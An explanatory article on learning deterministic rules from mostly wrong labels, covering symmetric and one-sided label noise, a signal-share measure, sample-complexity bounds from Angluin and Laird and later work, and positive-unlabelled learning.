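# Whether neural networks can learn a deterministic rule from mostly random outcomes

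## Random failure, wrong labels and what counts as a signal

In supervised learning, a neural network learns a task from examples, each of which pairs an input with a recorded answer, or label. Some labels are wrong. Researchers call these errors label noise, and since the 1980s they have asked how much of it a learner can tolerate. In an extreme case, the task has exactly one right answer for every input (a deterministic rule), but most of the labels are wrong by chance, and the question is whether a network trained on them can still learn the rule.

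A neural network can often learn a deterministic rule from mostly random outcomes. Chance errors scatter across the wrong answers, so the right answer can remain more common than any single wrong one even when most records are wrong, and a network with enough examples can learn it. In *Deep Learning is Robust to Massive Label Noise*, Rolnick, Veit and colleagues (2017) added 100 randomly labelled images for every correctly labelled one in MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, and their best network still read over 90% of new digits correctly. Learning can fail if the errors make a wrong answer as common as the right one, or more common. Even when the right answer is still the most common, a network needs more examples than it would with correct labels, and for some rules no known method finds the answer in a feasible time.

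### Training and testing a classifier

A classifier sorts inputs into K classes. For each input, the network computes K scores, z₁ to z_K, and the softmax function turns them into probabilities p_k = exp(z_k) / Σ_j exp(z_j). Training lowers the cross-entropy loss, −log p_y, where y is the recorded label. The loss is near zero when the network gives the recorded label a probability near one, and it grows without limit as that probability approaches zero. Gradient descent, the usual training algorithm, adjusts the network's weights in small steps that lower the average loss over a batch of examples. The trained network predicts the class with the highest score.

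This procedure does not distinguish right labels from wrong ones. *Robust Losses from Univariate Base Functions for Noisy-Label Learning* (2026) describes the deterministic case as one where, given the input, the correct class has probability 1 and every other class has probability 0. All the randomness then comes from how the labels are recorded. The correct answer for an input is its clean label, and the answer in the dataset, right or wrong, is its noisy label.

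A network can lower its training loss by learning the rule or by memorising the particular wrong labels in the training set, but memorisation does not help on new inputs. Lemire Paquin, Chaib-Draa and Giguère (2026), in *Symmetrization of Loss Functions for Robust Training of Neural Networks*, cite a 2017 experiment by Zhang and colleagues in which deep networks easily fitted purely random labels on large image collections. A high score on noisy training data is therefore no evidence that a network has found a pattern. Networks tend to fit the pattern before the noise, which *A Topological Signature of Learning under Noisy Labels* (2026) treats as well established. *Planning to Learn* (2026) shows this on MNIST with 30% of the training labels flipped. The probability that the network gave to the false labels fell early in training, then rose for the rest of it.

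The most important measure is generalisation, or accuracy on new inputs, which researchers try to score against clean labels. Suppose there are ten equally common classes and the labels are right 20% of the time. A network that had learned the rule perfectly would agree with only 20% of the noisy test labels, while random guessing would agree with 10% (the chance level, 1/K for K classes). Real test sets contain wrong labels too. *Neyman-Pearson multiclass classification under label noise via empirical likelihood* (2026) cites an estimate that roughly 5% of labels in real-world datasets are wrong, and warns that a score against noisy labels can overstate accuracy on clean data. This can happen when the training and test labels share the same mistakes, because a network that copies them is marked correct. Independent random errors instead make a good network look worse than it is.

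### Ways to be wrong at random

The simplest case has two classes. Angluin and Laird (1988), in *Learning From Noisy Examples*, imagined a customs official who learns to recognise smugglers from the results of searches. Occasionally a search misses a smuggler's contraband or finds somebody else's contraband in an innocent traveller's luggage. In their model, each traveller's verdict has the same independent probability of being reversed, called the noise rate, η.

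With more than two classes, symmetric noise makes an incorrect label equally likely to be any of the wrong classes. This is the standard laboratory condition, although *A Survey on Deep Learning with Noisy Labels* (2020) calls it unlikely to represent a realistic scenario.

Attempts can also fail at random when every outcome is labelled correctly. A correct recipe for growing a crystal might fail nine times in ten because of dust, while a wrong recipe never yields a crystal. This is called one-sided noise. A single success shows that the recipe is correct, but a single failure is only weak evidence that it is wrong. Reinforcement learning, in which a system tries out answers and training makes the rewarded ones more likely, adds scoring errors. A verifier (a program, a person or another model) marks each attempt right or wrong, and it sometimes rejects a right answer or accepts a wrong one.

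In all of these cases chance decides which records go wrong. Systematic errors push the same inputs or classes in the same direction every time, as when annotators keep mistaking one bird species for a similar one, so a larger dataset only repeats the mistake. *Rules of Thumb for Decision Models* (2026) tested labelled examples placed in a language model's prompt and found that wrong labels lowered accuracy by 13.2 percentage points more when they all named the same incorrect class than when they were spread over several. Systematic errors are common outside the laboratory, where the chance of a wrong label often depends on the input, as *Benchmarking Instance-Dependent Label Noise with Controlled Corruptions* (2026) points out. Errors chosen by an adversary are worse still, and far more harmful than random ones. Angluin and Laird cite a proof that no learner can succeed in general against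 such an adversary once the error rate reaches the inaccuracy that the user is willing to tolerate.

### Why mostly wrong labels can still carry a signal

In the ten-class example, suppose labels are right 20% of the time and errors are symmetric. The other 80% of labels are spread evenly over nine wrong classes, so each wrong class gets about 8.9%. Among 1,000 images of a seven, about 200 are labeled "seven" and about 89 are labeled "three". The correct label is more than twice as common as any single wrong label, even though most labels are wrong.

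Cross-entropy training rewards a network for finding that lead. If label k appears with frequency q_k on inputs of a certain kind, the average loss on those inputs is −Σ q_k log p_k, which is lowest when p_k = q_k for every class. The ideal network would therefore give "seven" a probability of 0.2 and each other digit 0.089. Its prediction would always be correct despite the low probability, because the prediction is the class with the highest score.

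Two classes leave much less room for wrong labels. If labels are wrong half the time, right and wrong are equally common and, in Angluin and Laird's words, the errors "destroy all possible information". Labels that are wrong more than half the time are informative again, because reversing them makes most of them right. If 90% are wrong, for example, reversing them makes 90% right. But a network trained on the unreversed labels in the ordinary way will learn the opposite of the rule. Something similar holds for ten classes when labels are right less than 10% of the time. The right class is then the rarest label, which is informative, but ordinary training gives it the lowest score. The threshold is therefore the chance level, which is 50% for two classes and 10% for ten.

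*Noisy Early Stopping for Noisy Labels* (2024) gives a related condition for noise that is not symmetric. The probabilities that link each true class to each recorded class form a square table, with the correct labels on the diagonal. The noise is "diagonally dominant" if each diagonal entry exceeds every other entry in its column. Symmetric noise meets this condition exactly when labels are right more often than chance.

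### One scale for different noise figures

Studies report noise in several incompatible ways, so it helps to convert them to a single number. Any symmetric noise that leaves labels right at least as often as chance is equivalent to the following lottery. With probability λ the record is the true label, and otherwise it is a uniform draw from all K classes, the true one included. This λ is the signal share. A label is then right with probability p = λ + (1−λ)/K, and solving for λ gives

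λ = (Kp − 1) / (K − 1).

For ten classes and p = 0.2, λ is 1/9, or about 0.111. λ always equals the gap between the right class's probability and each wrong class's probability, which here are 20% and 8.9%. With two classes, the formula reduces to λ = 1 − 2η. Youden's index J is the rate at which a verifier accepts right answers minus the rate at which it accepts wrong ones, and it also equals 1 − 2η when the verifier errs at rate η in both directions.

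Lemire Paquin and colleagues show that the expected loss on noisy data equals λ times the loss on clean data, plus (1−λ) times the average loss over all K possible labels, which doesn't depend on the true label.

Rolnick and colleagues instead report a dilution ratio α, the number of randomly labelled examples for each correctly labelled one, so λ = 1/(1+α). At α = 100, λ is just under 0.01, but 11 labels in 101 are right on average because a random label matches the true digit a tenth of the time. If every label were random, the average would be 10.1 in 101.

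Research on privacy provides an example in which p is known and can be converted to λ and α. In *Deep Learning with Label Differential Privacy*, Ghazi, Golowich and colleagues (2021) deliberately scrambled labels using randomised response, an old survey technique that protects people by making any single answer deniable. With K classes, the method keeps the true label with probability p = e^ε/(e^ε + K − 1), where a smaller ε means more privacy, and otherwise picks one of the other classes at random. For ε = 1 and ten classes, p = 2.718/11.718, or 23.2%. Then λ = (2.32 − 1)/9, or about 0.147, which corresponds to an α of about 5.8.

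The phrase "noise rate" has two meanings, and *Which Strategies Matter for Noisy Label Classification?* (2020) found both in earlier work. Let r be the reported rate. Some researchers redraw a share r of the labels from all K classes, so that λ = 1 − r. Others replace a share r with one of the other K − 1 classes, so that p = 1 − r and λ = 1 − Kr/(K−1). The difference is small at low noise. At "90% noise" with ten classes, the first method leaves λ = 0.1, which is workable, while the second leaves λ = 0, which means there is no signal to learn from.

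*XMix* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes its label noise in two inconsistent ways, which could easily mislead a reader. It reports 92.7% accuracy at 95% symmetric noise on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. In the text, the noise flips a label to any other class, which would make labels right 5% of the time, well below chance. But the paper's formula for the probability of a right label, 1 − r(K−1)/K, corresponds to redrawing the label from all classes. That gives p = 1 − 0.95 × 0.9 = 14.5%, and so λ = (1.45 − 1)/9 = 0.05. The reported accuracy is plausible only if the formula describes the noise correctly. The noisy labels also don't account for all of that accuracy, because the method used image features from a network trained beforehand without labels.

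| Noise as reported | Right label | Each wrong label | λ | α |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two classes, η = 0.4 | 60% | 40% | 0.20 | 4 |
| Ten classes, randomised response with ε = 1 | 23.2% | 8.5% | 0.147 | 5.8 |
| Ten classes, labels right 20% of the time | 20% | 8.9% | 0.111 | 8 |
| Ten classes, "95% noise", redrawn from all ten | 14.5% | 9.5% | 0.05 | 19 |
| Ten classes, 100 random labels per clean one | 10.9% | 9.9% | 0.0099 | 100 |
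| Ten classes, "90% noise", moved to the other nine | 10% | 10% | 0 | none |

λ measures the quality of one label and leaves out how many labels there are. On CIFAR-10, Ghazi and colleagues reached 59.96% accuracy with plain randomised response at λ = 0.147. Rolnick and colleagues reached about 85% with dirtier labels, at λ = 0.091 (α = 10). Their networks differed, but so did the amount of truth in the data. Dilution keeps every clean label and piles random ones on top, while randomised response overwrites most of the clean labels it started with. A comparison between two noise levels means little unless it also states what happened to the number of correct labels.

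### Averaging and pooling

There are two ways to detect a small surplus of the correct label over each wrong one. One is averaging, which means collecting many labels for the same input and taking the most common. If an image has 100 independent labels, each with a 20% chance of being right, the true class gets 20 votes on average and each other class about nine, so the most common label is usually correct. With only one label, the best guess from that label alone is right 20% of the time.

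Pooling combines labels from different inputs that follow the same rule. For example, one image of a seven might be labeled "three", another "nine" and a third "seven". A network that treats the three images alike learns from all three labels together. When each input appears only once, the network can learn the rule only by pooling.

In their main experiments, Rolnick and colleagues used each image once with its correct label and many times with random ones. Averaging each image's labels cannot explain their result. At α = 100, an image's 101 labels include about 11 right ones and about 10 for each wrong digit, with random fluctuations of about three either way. A simple calculation suggests that a vote among them would pick the right digit about one time in six, but the network got nine in ten right on images it had never seen. The researchers also tested this directly with 2,500 clean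 labels, drawing the randomly labelled images either from the same 2,500 or from the rest of MNIST. The results were essentially identical.

Anyone who pays for labels has to choose between averaging and pooling. Khetan, Lipton and Anandkumar (2017), in *Learning From Noisy Singly-labeled Data*, compared spending a fixed budget on several labels each for a few images with spending it on one label each for many. They simulated "hammers", workers who are always right, and "spammers", who answer uniformly at random, so the share of hammers is exactly λ. On CIFAR-10 with λ = 0.2, one label per image on as many images as possible gave the lowest error. Their theory, for two classes, supports single labels once workers are right at least 82.5% of the time, and in the experiments the advantage held at much lower quality. However, their algorithm used a record of which worker had supplied each label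 to discount workers who kept disagreeing with the network, which is impossible when the noise is anonymous. A more standard method that didn't use the network to judge workers did better with five labels per image than with one.

When an input has several labels, reducing them to a majority vote before training may be a mistake. *How many labelers do you have?* (2022) finds that training on every individual label works better when the model fits the data well, and that majority votes give slower but more robust learning.

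Pooling labels works only if the rule relates the answers for different inputs. Li and colleagues rely on similarity, the most familiar such relation. Their method finds each image's ten nearest neighbours in a space of visual features and assumes that they mostly share a class. If the right answers were an arbitrary list, with no relation between one input and the next, labels on other inputs would be useless and the learner would have only a single noisy label for each answer. Angluin and Laird's method doesn't require similar inputs. It starts with a finite list of candidate rules and picks the one that disagrees with the fewest labels in the sample, so every label is evidence for or against every rule on the list.

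## How many noisy examples are enough in theory

With enough data, cross-entropy training favours the right answer even when most labels are wrong. Symmetric noise scales down the expected loss on the true label and adds a term that treats all K classes alike. That term pushes the network to spread probability evenly across the classes, without favouring any particular wrong one. With ten classes and a signal share λ of 0.1, the ideal network assigns a probability of 19% to the right class and 9% to each of the others.

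This argument is about averages over unlimited data. In a real dataset the averages fluctuate, and learning the rule lowers the loss by only a small amount in comparison. A network that gives each of ten classes 10% has a loss of ln 10, or 2.303, on every label. The ideal network averages 2.266, which is only 0.037 lower, and its loss varies between 1.66 on right labels and 2.41 on wrong ones. By a simple calculation, it takes about 250 examples before the difference in average loss is twice its standard error. That calculation compares just two networks, but a learner has to choose among an enormous number of possible rules, and the more candidates there are, the more likely it is that a wrong one fits the noise by chance.

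### Picking one rule out of a million

Angluin and Laird worked out how many examples are enough to guard against this kind of luck. Their learner considers N candidate rules for a two-class problem and picks the one that disagrees with the fewest examples. One candidate is correct, and the noise rate η is below one half. The learner succeeds if the chosen rule is wrong on less than a fraction ε of new inputs, and it must succeed with probability at least 1−δ. If their customs official will accept being wrong about 20% of travellers and wants to be 98% sure of doing at least that well, then ε = 0.2 and δ = 0.02.

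With clean labels, the learner can discard every rule that disagrees with an example. A rule with error ε or more agrees with all m examples with probability at most (1−ε)^m, which is less than e^(−εm). If there are N candidate rules including the true one, fewer than N have error that high, so (1/ε) ln(N/δ) examples are enough to eliminate all of those with probability at least 1−δ. For a million rules, ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, this comes to about 168 examples. With noisy labels the method can fail, because a single wrong label may eliminate the true rule.

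With noisy labels the learner has to count disagreements instead. Suppose a rule gives the wrong answer on a fraction w of inputs. It disagrees with a record if the rule is wrong and the label is right, which has probability w(1−η), or if the rule is right and the label is wrong, which has probability (1−w)η. The sum is

η + w(1−2η).

The true rule has w = 0, so it disagrees with a fraction η of the labels. Any rule with error ε or more disagrees with at least a fraction η + ε(1−2η). Random flips therefore leave the candidate rules in the same expected order as clean labels would, even if none of the candidates is perfect (Diochnos, 2026, *Fundamentals for Binary Classification Under Label Noise*).

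The gap can be small. With ε = 0.1 and η = 0.4, the true rule disagrees with 40% of labels and a rule with 10% error disagrees with 42%. To tell them apart reliably, the learner needs to measure each rule's rate to within half the gap. Write s for the gap, ε(1−2η). Hoeffding's inequality, a standard limit on how far an average of independent observations strays from its expected value, puts the chance of a larger miss at no more than 2 exp(−ms²/2) for each rule. Over all N rules, the chance of at least one such miss is at most 2N exp(−ms²/2). Setting this equal to δ and solving for m gives Angluin and Laird's bound:

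m ≥ 2 ln(2N/δ) / (ε²(1−2η)²).

For a million rules, ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, the formula gives about 3,500 examples at η = 0, 87,500 at η = 0.4 and 8.75 million at η = 0.49. Going from 40% wrong labels to 49% makes the gap to 50% ten times smaller, so it takes a hundred times as many examples. Going from a million rules to a billion at η = 0.4 would raise the number of examples only from 87,500 to about 122,000, because N enters the formula only through its logarithm.

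The formula requires the noise rate η, or an upper limit on it below one half. A learner can estimate this limit from the noisy data alone. On average, the true rule disagrees with the data at rate η and every other rule disagrees at least as often, so the lowest observed disagreement rate is an estimate of η. Angluin and Laird start with a guess of 1/4 for the limit and check whether the best rule's disagreement rate is comfortably below it. If not, they move the guess halfway to 1/2 (3/8, then 7/16 and so on) and draw a larger sample. They show that this only slightly increases the total number of examples.

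### Why most of the data cancel out

The formula overstates how many examples are needed to reach a given accuracy. At η = 0 it gives 3,500 examples when 168 are enough, because it grows as 1/ε² while the clean-label bound grows as 1/ε.

The waste comes from measuring each rule's disagreement rate separately, even though all the rules are scored against the same labels. Where a candidate gives the same answer as the true rule, a wrong label counts equally against both, so only the inputs on which they differ can separate them. Suppose we have 8,400 examples, with η = 0.4, and a candidate is wrong on 10% of inputs. The two rules differ on about 840 examples. The true rule should match about 504 of those labels and the candidate about 336. The candidate can match as many labels as the true rule only if the noise flips at least half of the 840.

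A standard bound puts the chance of this at no more than exp(−εm(1−2η)²/2). Multiplying by N and solving for m as before gives

m ≥ 2 ln(N/δ) / (ε(1−2η)²),

which is about 8,400 examples at 40% noise and 840,000 at 49%. Angluin and Laird credit Laird with an earlier improvement from 1/ε² to 1/ε.

Most families of rules are infinite, so N has to be replaced, usually by the Vapnik–Chervonenkis dimension, d, which is the largest number of inputs that the rules can label in every possible combination. Take rules of the form "everything above this threshold is positive". They can label a single number either way, but they can't make the lower of two numbers positive and the higher one negative, so d = 1. A list of a million rules has d of at most 19, because it would take at least 2²⁰ rules, which is more than a million, to label 20 inputs in every combination.

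*Randomized Hypotheses and Minimum Disagreement Hypothesis for Learning with Noise* proves that picking the rule with the fewest disagreements takes on the order of

d / (ε(1−2η)²)

examples, apart from logarithmic factors. It also shows that no method can do significantly better in general, using a lower bound by Simon (1993), in *General Bounds on the Number of Examples Needed for Learning Probabilistic Concepts*. Simon studied rules that give each input a probability of being positive. A deterministic rule seen through random flips is a special case, in which the probability is always either η or 1−η.

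Massart and Nédélec (2006), in *Risk bounds for statistical learning*, reached the same order by a different method. They measured how much more often a learned rule disagrees with noisy labels than the best rule does, and found upper and lower bounds of order d/(m(1−2η)), again up to a logarithm. Dividing by 1−2η converts this excess into error on clean labels and squares the factor. The first factor reflects the difficulty of finding a rule that does well on noisy labels, and the second arises because a rule can be badly wrong and still match noisy labels almost as often as the true rule does. With fewer than about d/(1−2η)² examples, their bound no longer guarantees anything about clean accuracy.

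### Counting information instead of mistakes

These lower bounds apply to every possible learning method, including algorithms nobody has thought of yet. Gentile and Helmbold (1998) give an especially direct argument for this in *Improved Lower Bounds for Learning from Noisy Examples*. A learner needs a certain amount of information to identify the right rule, all of it must come from the examples, and each example supplies a limited amount. The number of examples must therefore be at least the information needed divided by the most that one example can supply. The argument holds even for a learner that already knows the noise rate and how often each input occurs.

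Fano's inequality, a result from information theory, gives the numerator of the fraction. Suppose there are N rules so different that no single answer is within ε of two of them. To pick the right one with probability 1−δ, a learner needs at least (1−δ) log₂(N−1) − 1 bits of information. For a million rules and δ = 0.05, this is 17.9 bits, or 12.4 nats (one nat is about 1.44 bits). A clean two-class label carries at most ln 2, or 0.693 nats. This maximum drops to 0.020 nats if 40% of labels are wrong, and to 0.0002 nats if 49% are wrong.

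The table compares the resulting minimum with the two upper bounds. Every entry comes directly from the formulas, with a million rules, ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05. In the clean row, the third column is for discarding every rule that disagrees with the data.

| Noise rate η | Enough, by Angluin and Laird's formula | Enough, counting only inputs where the rules differ | Fewest that could possibly do |
|---|---|---|---|
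| 0 | 3,500 | 168 | 18 |
| 0.4 | 87,500 | 8,400 | 620 |
| 0.49 | 8.75 million | 840,000 | 62,000 |

Accuracy accounts for most of the remaining gap. The last column covers the easiest case, in which the rules differ so widely that every label helps to separate them. If they differ on only a few inputs, most labels don't help identify the right rule.

Gentile and Helmbold constructed a family of rules by dividing a line into k equal stretches and each stretch into 1/(4ε) slots. Each rule marks one slot in every stretch as positive and everything else as negative. If ε = 0.01, each stretch has 25 slots and only 4% of inputs are positive. In clean data, a single positive label reveals the marked slot in its stretch. With 40% noise, about 40% of the negatives are also labeled positive, so the real positives are hard to distinguish.

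For this family, clean data require on the order of d/ε examples. If the noise rate stays fixed above zero, the requirement becomes (d/(ε(1−2η)²)) log(1/ε). Because of the extra logarithm, noise multiplies the number of examples needed by a larger factor as the accuracy target rises. At 40% noise and ε = 0.01, a calculation from their construction gives 0.168 nats of information for a clean label and 0.0031 for a noisy one, a ratio of 54. At ε = 0.001 the ratio is 81. Gentile and Helmbold show that the same lower bound holds for more ordinary families, such as half-spaces, which divide the inputs with a flat boundary. Massart and Nédélec also found that the logarithm is unavoidable for half-spaces.

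### How many noisy labels equal one clean label

The same approach puts a rough price on labels with more than two classes. Suppose that there are K equally common classes, that a label is right with probability p and that the errors are symmetric. Mutual information is the average logarithm of a ratio: how often a label appears when a particular class is the true one, divided by how often it appears overall, which is 1/K. A right label has a ratio of p/(1/K), or Kp. Each wrong label appears with probability (1−p)/(K−1), so its ratio is K(1−p)/(K−1). Weighting the two logarithms by how often they occur gives

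I = p ln(Kp) + (1−p) ln(K(1−p)/(K−1)).

A clean label has p = 1 and carries ln K nats, so it takes ln K / I noisy labels to carry as much information as one clean label. For ten classes and λ = 0.1, I is 0.037, which is exactly how much lower the ideal network's loss was than that of a network that had learned nothing. The two values match because a network that learns the rule from noisy labels can gain at most the information those labels carry about the rule.

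*Who Said What* (Guan, Gulshan and colleagues, 2017) used this formula to predict that 60,000 ten-class labels, each with a 20% chance of being right, are worth about 1,148 clean ones. In its MNIST experiment, the actual figure was about 1,000.

The table gives the exchange rate for three numbers of classes. These are calculations from the formula and not measurements.

| Classes, K | Labels right at λ = 0.1 | Nats in a clean label | Nats in a noisy label at λ = 0.1 | Noisy labels per clean one, λ = 0.1 | Noisy labels per clean one, λ = 0.01 |
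|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 55% | 0.693 | 0.0050 | 138 | 13,900 |
| 10 | 19% | 2.303 | 0.0366 | 63 | 5,250 |
| 1,000 | 10.1% | 6.908 | 0.371 | 19 | 420 |

The last two columns show how the exchange rate rises as the signal weakens. When λ falls from 0.1 to 0.01, the rate rises by a factor of 100 with two classes, 83 with ten and 23 with a thousand. It scales as 1/λ² with two classes, and the scaling moves towards 1/λ as the number of classes grows.

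Rewriting the formula in terms of λ helps to explain this. The two ratios become 1 + (K−1)λ for a right label and 1−λ for a wrong one. If (K−1)λ is much smaller than 1, the right label is only slightly more common than each wrong label, and the information is approximately

I ≈ (K−1)λ²/2.

The square appears because right labels are weak evidence for the truth and wrong labels are weak evidence against it, so the two nearly cancel when averaged. For λ = 0.1, the approximation is almost perfect with two classes. With ten classes it gives 0.045, which is about a fifth too high, and with a thousand it gives 5.0, which is too far from the true value of 0.371 to be useful.

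With a thousand classes, the right label makes up only a tenth of the records, but each wrong label makes up just 0.09%, so the right label is more than 100 times as common as any other. Suppose a learner has 20 labels for inputs that it knows belong to the same class. On average two of them are right, and there is only about a 15% chance that any of the wrong ones match each other. A class that appears twice is therefore probably the true one. The learner mostly needs to see enough right labels, and the number of labels this takes is proportional to 1/λ. With two classes, the wrong labels all name the same class, and the learner has to detect a lead of 55 to 45 by counting.

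Counting disagreements between rules gives a similar pattern. If the correct label has frequency p and each wrong label has frequency q, the number of examples that guarantees success is at most 1/(√p − √q)² times the number for clean labels. For λ = 0.1, this factor is about 200 for two classes, 54 for ten and 12 for a thousand. These differ from the 138, 63 and 19 in the table, so a clean equivalent is only approximate. It also assumes that the learner knows nothing about the answer in advance. As Gentile and Helmbold's slots show, the ratio of noisy to clean examples changes when some answers are much rarer than others, or when the learner has already learned most of the rule and is correcting the last few mistakes.

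Correct labels carry much less information when they are hidden among random ones. A collection of 60,000 correct ten-class labels and six million random ones carries about as much information as 1,130 labels known to be correct.

*Learning in the Presence of Corruption* (van Rooyen and Williamson, 2015) derives a rule for deciding which labels to buy first. Correcting a loss function for noise makes its values larger by some factor. The rule multiplies the price of each kind of label by the square of that factor and ranks the kinds from lowest adjusted price to highest. If a two-class learner scores +1 for a disagreement and −1 for an agreement, the factor is 1/(1−2η), where η is the noise rate. Labels with 40% noise are then worth buying only if they cost less than 1/25 as much as clean ones. The information formula gives a slightly stricter limit of about 1/34.

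Van Rooyen and Williamson also find that any noise that can be mathematically undone changes the constants in their bounds but not the rate of learning. In their bounds, the error shrinks as 1/√m, which is slower than a learner can achieve when the noise is random and the true rule is on the list. In that faster setting, the logarithm in Gentile and Helmbold's bound means that noise can also change the rate.

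### What the guarantees assume

All of these results depend on chance deciding which labels may be wrong, which matters more than whether every flip is random. Diochnos considers an adversary who may flip a label only when a biased coin permits it. Learning by counting disagreements is statistically no harder against this adversary than under random flips, because the adversary can differ from random flips only by leaving more labels correct.

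An adversary who can also choose the input is far more dangerous. Suppose that two rules differ on only one input, which turns up 10% of the time, and that the target is an error below 10%. With probability η, the adversary replaces each example with that input and the wrong label. The input then appears with the wrong label at frequency η and with the right one at frequency 0.1(1−η). When η = 0.1/1.1, or about 9.1%, these frequencies are equal and the data look identical whichever rule is true. In general, reaching an error below ε requires a noise rate below ε/(1+ε), however much data there is. Blanc, Huang and colleagues (2025) explain in *Is nasty noise actually harder than malicious noise?* that random flips at any fixed rate below one half permit arbitrarily high accuracy, while adversaries of this kind keep the error at roughly the noise rate or above.

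The noise rate may vary from input to input, but it has to stay below one half for every input, not just on average. Angluin and Laird give an example with two inputs, both truly positive. The first turns up 10% of the time, and its labels are wrong 60% of the time. The second turns up 90% of the time, and its labels are wrong 48% of the time. Overall, the true rule disagrees with the 49.2% of labels that are wrong. A rule that calls the first input negative disagrees with only 47.2% of labels, so with enough data the learner will pick this wrong rule.

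Massart and Nédélec's bounds still apply if every input's labels are right more often than wrong by at least some fixed margin, which takes the place of 1−2η. For several classes, *Label Noise* (2024) proves a lower bound that separates inputs by the strength of their signal. On inputs with a strong enough signal, the error grows in inverse proportion to the signal's strength as it weakens. On inputs with no signal, the learner can only guess among the K classes, so its error stays at 1−1/K however large the dataset becomes.

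The true rule also has to be among the candidates. If it isn't, random noise doesn't change how the candidates rank by error, so the learner will tend towards the best of them, but its error can't fall below that rule's.

The last assumption is unlimited computation. With 100 yes-or-no features, there are 2¹⁰⁰ rules that call an input positive when every feature in some chosen set is present. For ε = 0.1, δ = 0.05 and 40% noise, Angluin and Laird's formula gives about 365,000 examples, which is a modest dataset. But counting every rule's disagreements with those examples would mean checking about 10³⁰ rules. This family of rules has a faster method, but for some others no feasible method is known.

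The theory doesn't fit neural networks well. Gradient descent doesn't go through a list of rules and count disagreements, so the theory doesn't guarantee that it will find the best one. The list would also be extremely long, since a network with 100,000 weights, each stored in 32 bits, has up to 2^(3,200,000) settings. At 40% noise and ε = 0.1, even the sharper formula gives about 1.1 billion examples. That is enough for any learner that picks the setting with the fewest disagreements, even on the hardest task, but it is a poor estimate of how many examples a network needs on a task that suits it.

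## Rare successes that are never false, and failures that carry information

Under symmetric noise, a learner has to count labels to find the right answer. With one-sided noise, as in the crystal recipes, a right method succeeds with a small probability s and a wrong method never succeeds, so the learner only has to wait for the first success.

### The cost of a lucky success

A right method fails n times in a row with probability (1−s)ⁿ. For a 95% chance of at least one success, this has to be 0.05 or less, so

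n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln(1−s) ≈ 3/s.

At s = 1%, that is 2.996/0.01005, or about 300 trials, and at s = 0.1% it is about 3,000. When s = 1%, each failure multiplies the odds that the method is right by only 0.99, but 300 failures in a row multiply them by about 0.05.

Now suppose that wrong methods also succeed by luck, with probability b. The usual formula for comparing two success rates gives the number of trials for each method:

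n = (z₁ + z₂)² × [s(1−s) + b(1−b)] / (s−b)².

Here z₁ = 1.645 limits false alarms to 5% in a one-sided test, and z₂ = 0.842 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference (the test's power). For s = 2% and b = 1%, the result is 6.18 × 0.0295 / 0.0001, or about 1,800 trials of each method. That is six times the 300 above, even though the right method now succeeds twice as often.

When the rates s and b are both small, the number of trials needed for each method, n, is proportional to (s+b)/(s−b)². If b = 0, n is proportional to 1/s. As b approaches s, n grows roughly as the inverse square of the gap between them, so distinguishing a rate of 1.5% from 1% takes about 6,100 trials of each method.

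Even very rare lucky successes can make the right method hard to identify if there are many wrong ones. Suppose one right method with s = 1% is among a thousand wrong ones that each succeed once in 10,000 trials. After 300 trials of each, the right method has about three successes on average, but about 30 of the wrong methods have at least one. A method picked at random from those that have succeeded is right only about 3% of the time. If two successes are required, the right method passes with 80% probability, and on average fewer than one wrong method does.

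### Learning a rule from one-sided errors

The same asymmetry helps a learner find a whole rule. Suppose the rule marks each input as positive or negative, positives succeed with probability s, and negatives never succeed. Diochnos describes this as a special case of noise with a separate error rate for each true class, where the two rates typically have to sum to less than one for the rule to be learnable. Here they are 1−s and 0, so the rule remains learnable even if 99% of positives are recorded as failures. The limit of one half applies only when both classes have the same error rate.

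However, Angluin and Laird's method of picking the rule with the fewest disagreements no longer works. At s = 1%, the true rule disagrees with 99% of the records for positive inputs, while a rule that labels every input negative disagrees with only 1% of them.

Simon's *PAC-Learning in the Presence of One-sided Classification Noise* analyses a strategy called "Minimum One-sided Disagreement". The learner discards every rule that contradicts a trustworthy label, then picks the remaining rule that disagrees with the fewest untrustworthy labels. With rare successes, this means picking a rule that predicts success for every observed success and for as few observed failures as possible. Simon proved an upper bound on the number of examples this strategy needs and a lower bound for any strategy, and the two match up to a logarithmic factor.

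A short calculation for a list of N rules shows how the cost depends on s. A wrong rule misses some true positives, or calls some negatives positive, or both. It can beat the true rule only if none of the positives it misses ever succeeds and it calls no more failures positive than the true rule does. If its total error is at least ε, a standard bound puts the chance of this over m examples at no more than (1 − ε(1−√(1−s)))^m. Multiplying by N and solving for m as before gives

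m ≥ ln(N/δ) / (ε(1−√(1−s))) ≈ 2 ln(N/δ) / (εs) for small s.

For a million rules, ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, this is 168 examples at s = 1, the same as for clean labels, and about 33,500 at s = 1%. Symmetric noise with the same Youden's index of 0.01 has 49.5% of labels wrong, and the corresponding formula gives about 3.4 million examples. One-sided errors require about a hundredth as many examples here because the number needed grows as 1/s instead of 1/s².

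Finding the chosen rule can still be slow. Simon notes that the strategy often leads to NP-hard problems, which have no known fast general method, but gives efficient algorithms for some simple families, including unions of intervals and axis-aligned rectangles.

### When only the successes are on record

Many datasets list some positives and leave everything else unlabelled. Elkan and Noto (2008), in *Learning Classifiers from Only Positive and Unlabeled Data*, give the example of a database of proteins that carry signals across cell membranes. The database has no list of proteins that don't belong, and it is missing many that do. Learning from such records is called positive-unlabelled learning. It is the same one-sided problem, with s as the chance that a true positive is listed.

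Elkan and Noto assume that s is the same for every positive, so the recorded positives are a random sample of all of them. For an input x, it follows that

P(recorded | x) = s × P(positive | x).

A classifier trained to separate recorded inputs from unrecorded ones estimates the left-hand side, and dividing its output by s gives the probability that x is positive. If the rule is deterministic, the ideal classifier outputs s for positives and zero for negatives. At s = 1%, the usual cut-off of 50% would classify everything as negative, but a cut-off of s/2 recovers the rule. Ranking inputs by how likely they are to be positive doesn't require s, because dividing by a constant doesn't change the order.

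The learner can estimate s by averaging the classifier's output over recorded positives that were not used in training. This assumes those inputs are certain to be positive, which a deterministic rule guarantees. In a simulation with 500 positive and 1,000 negative points, Elkan and Noto labelled 20% of the positives and estimated s as 0.193 from just 20 of the labelled points.

They also tested the correction on protein records, using 2,453 known positives and 4,906 unlabelled records, of which 348 were positive. Dividing by s gave 94.97% accuracy, against 96.00% for a classifier trained on the true labels. A second method, which counted each unlabelled record as partly positive and partly negative, reached 95.68%. But about 88% of the positives in this dataset were already known, so the experiment shows that the correction can handle a few missing positives but provides little evidence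 about rare success.

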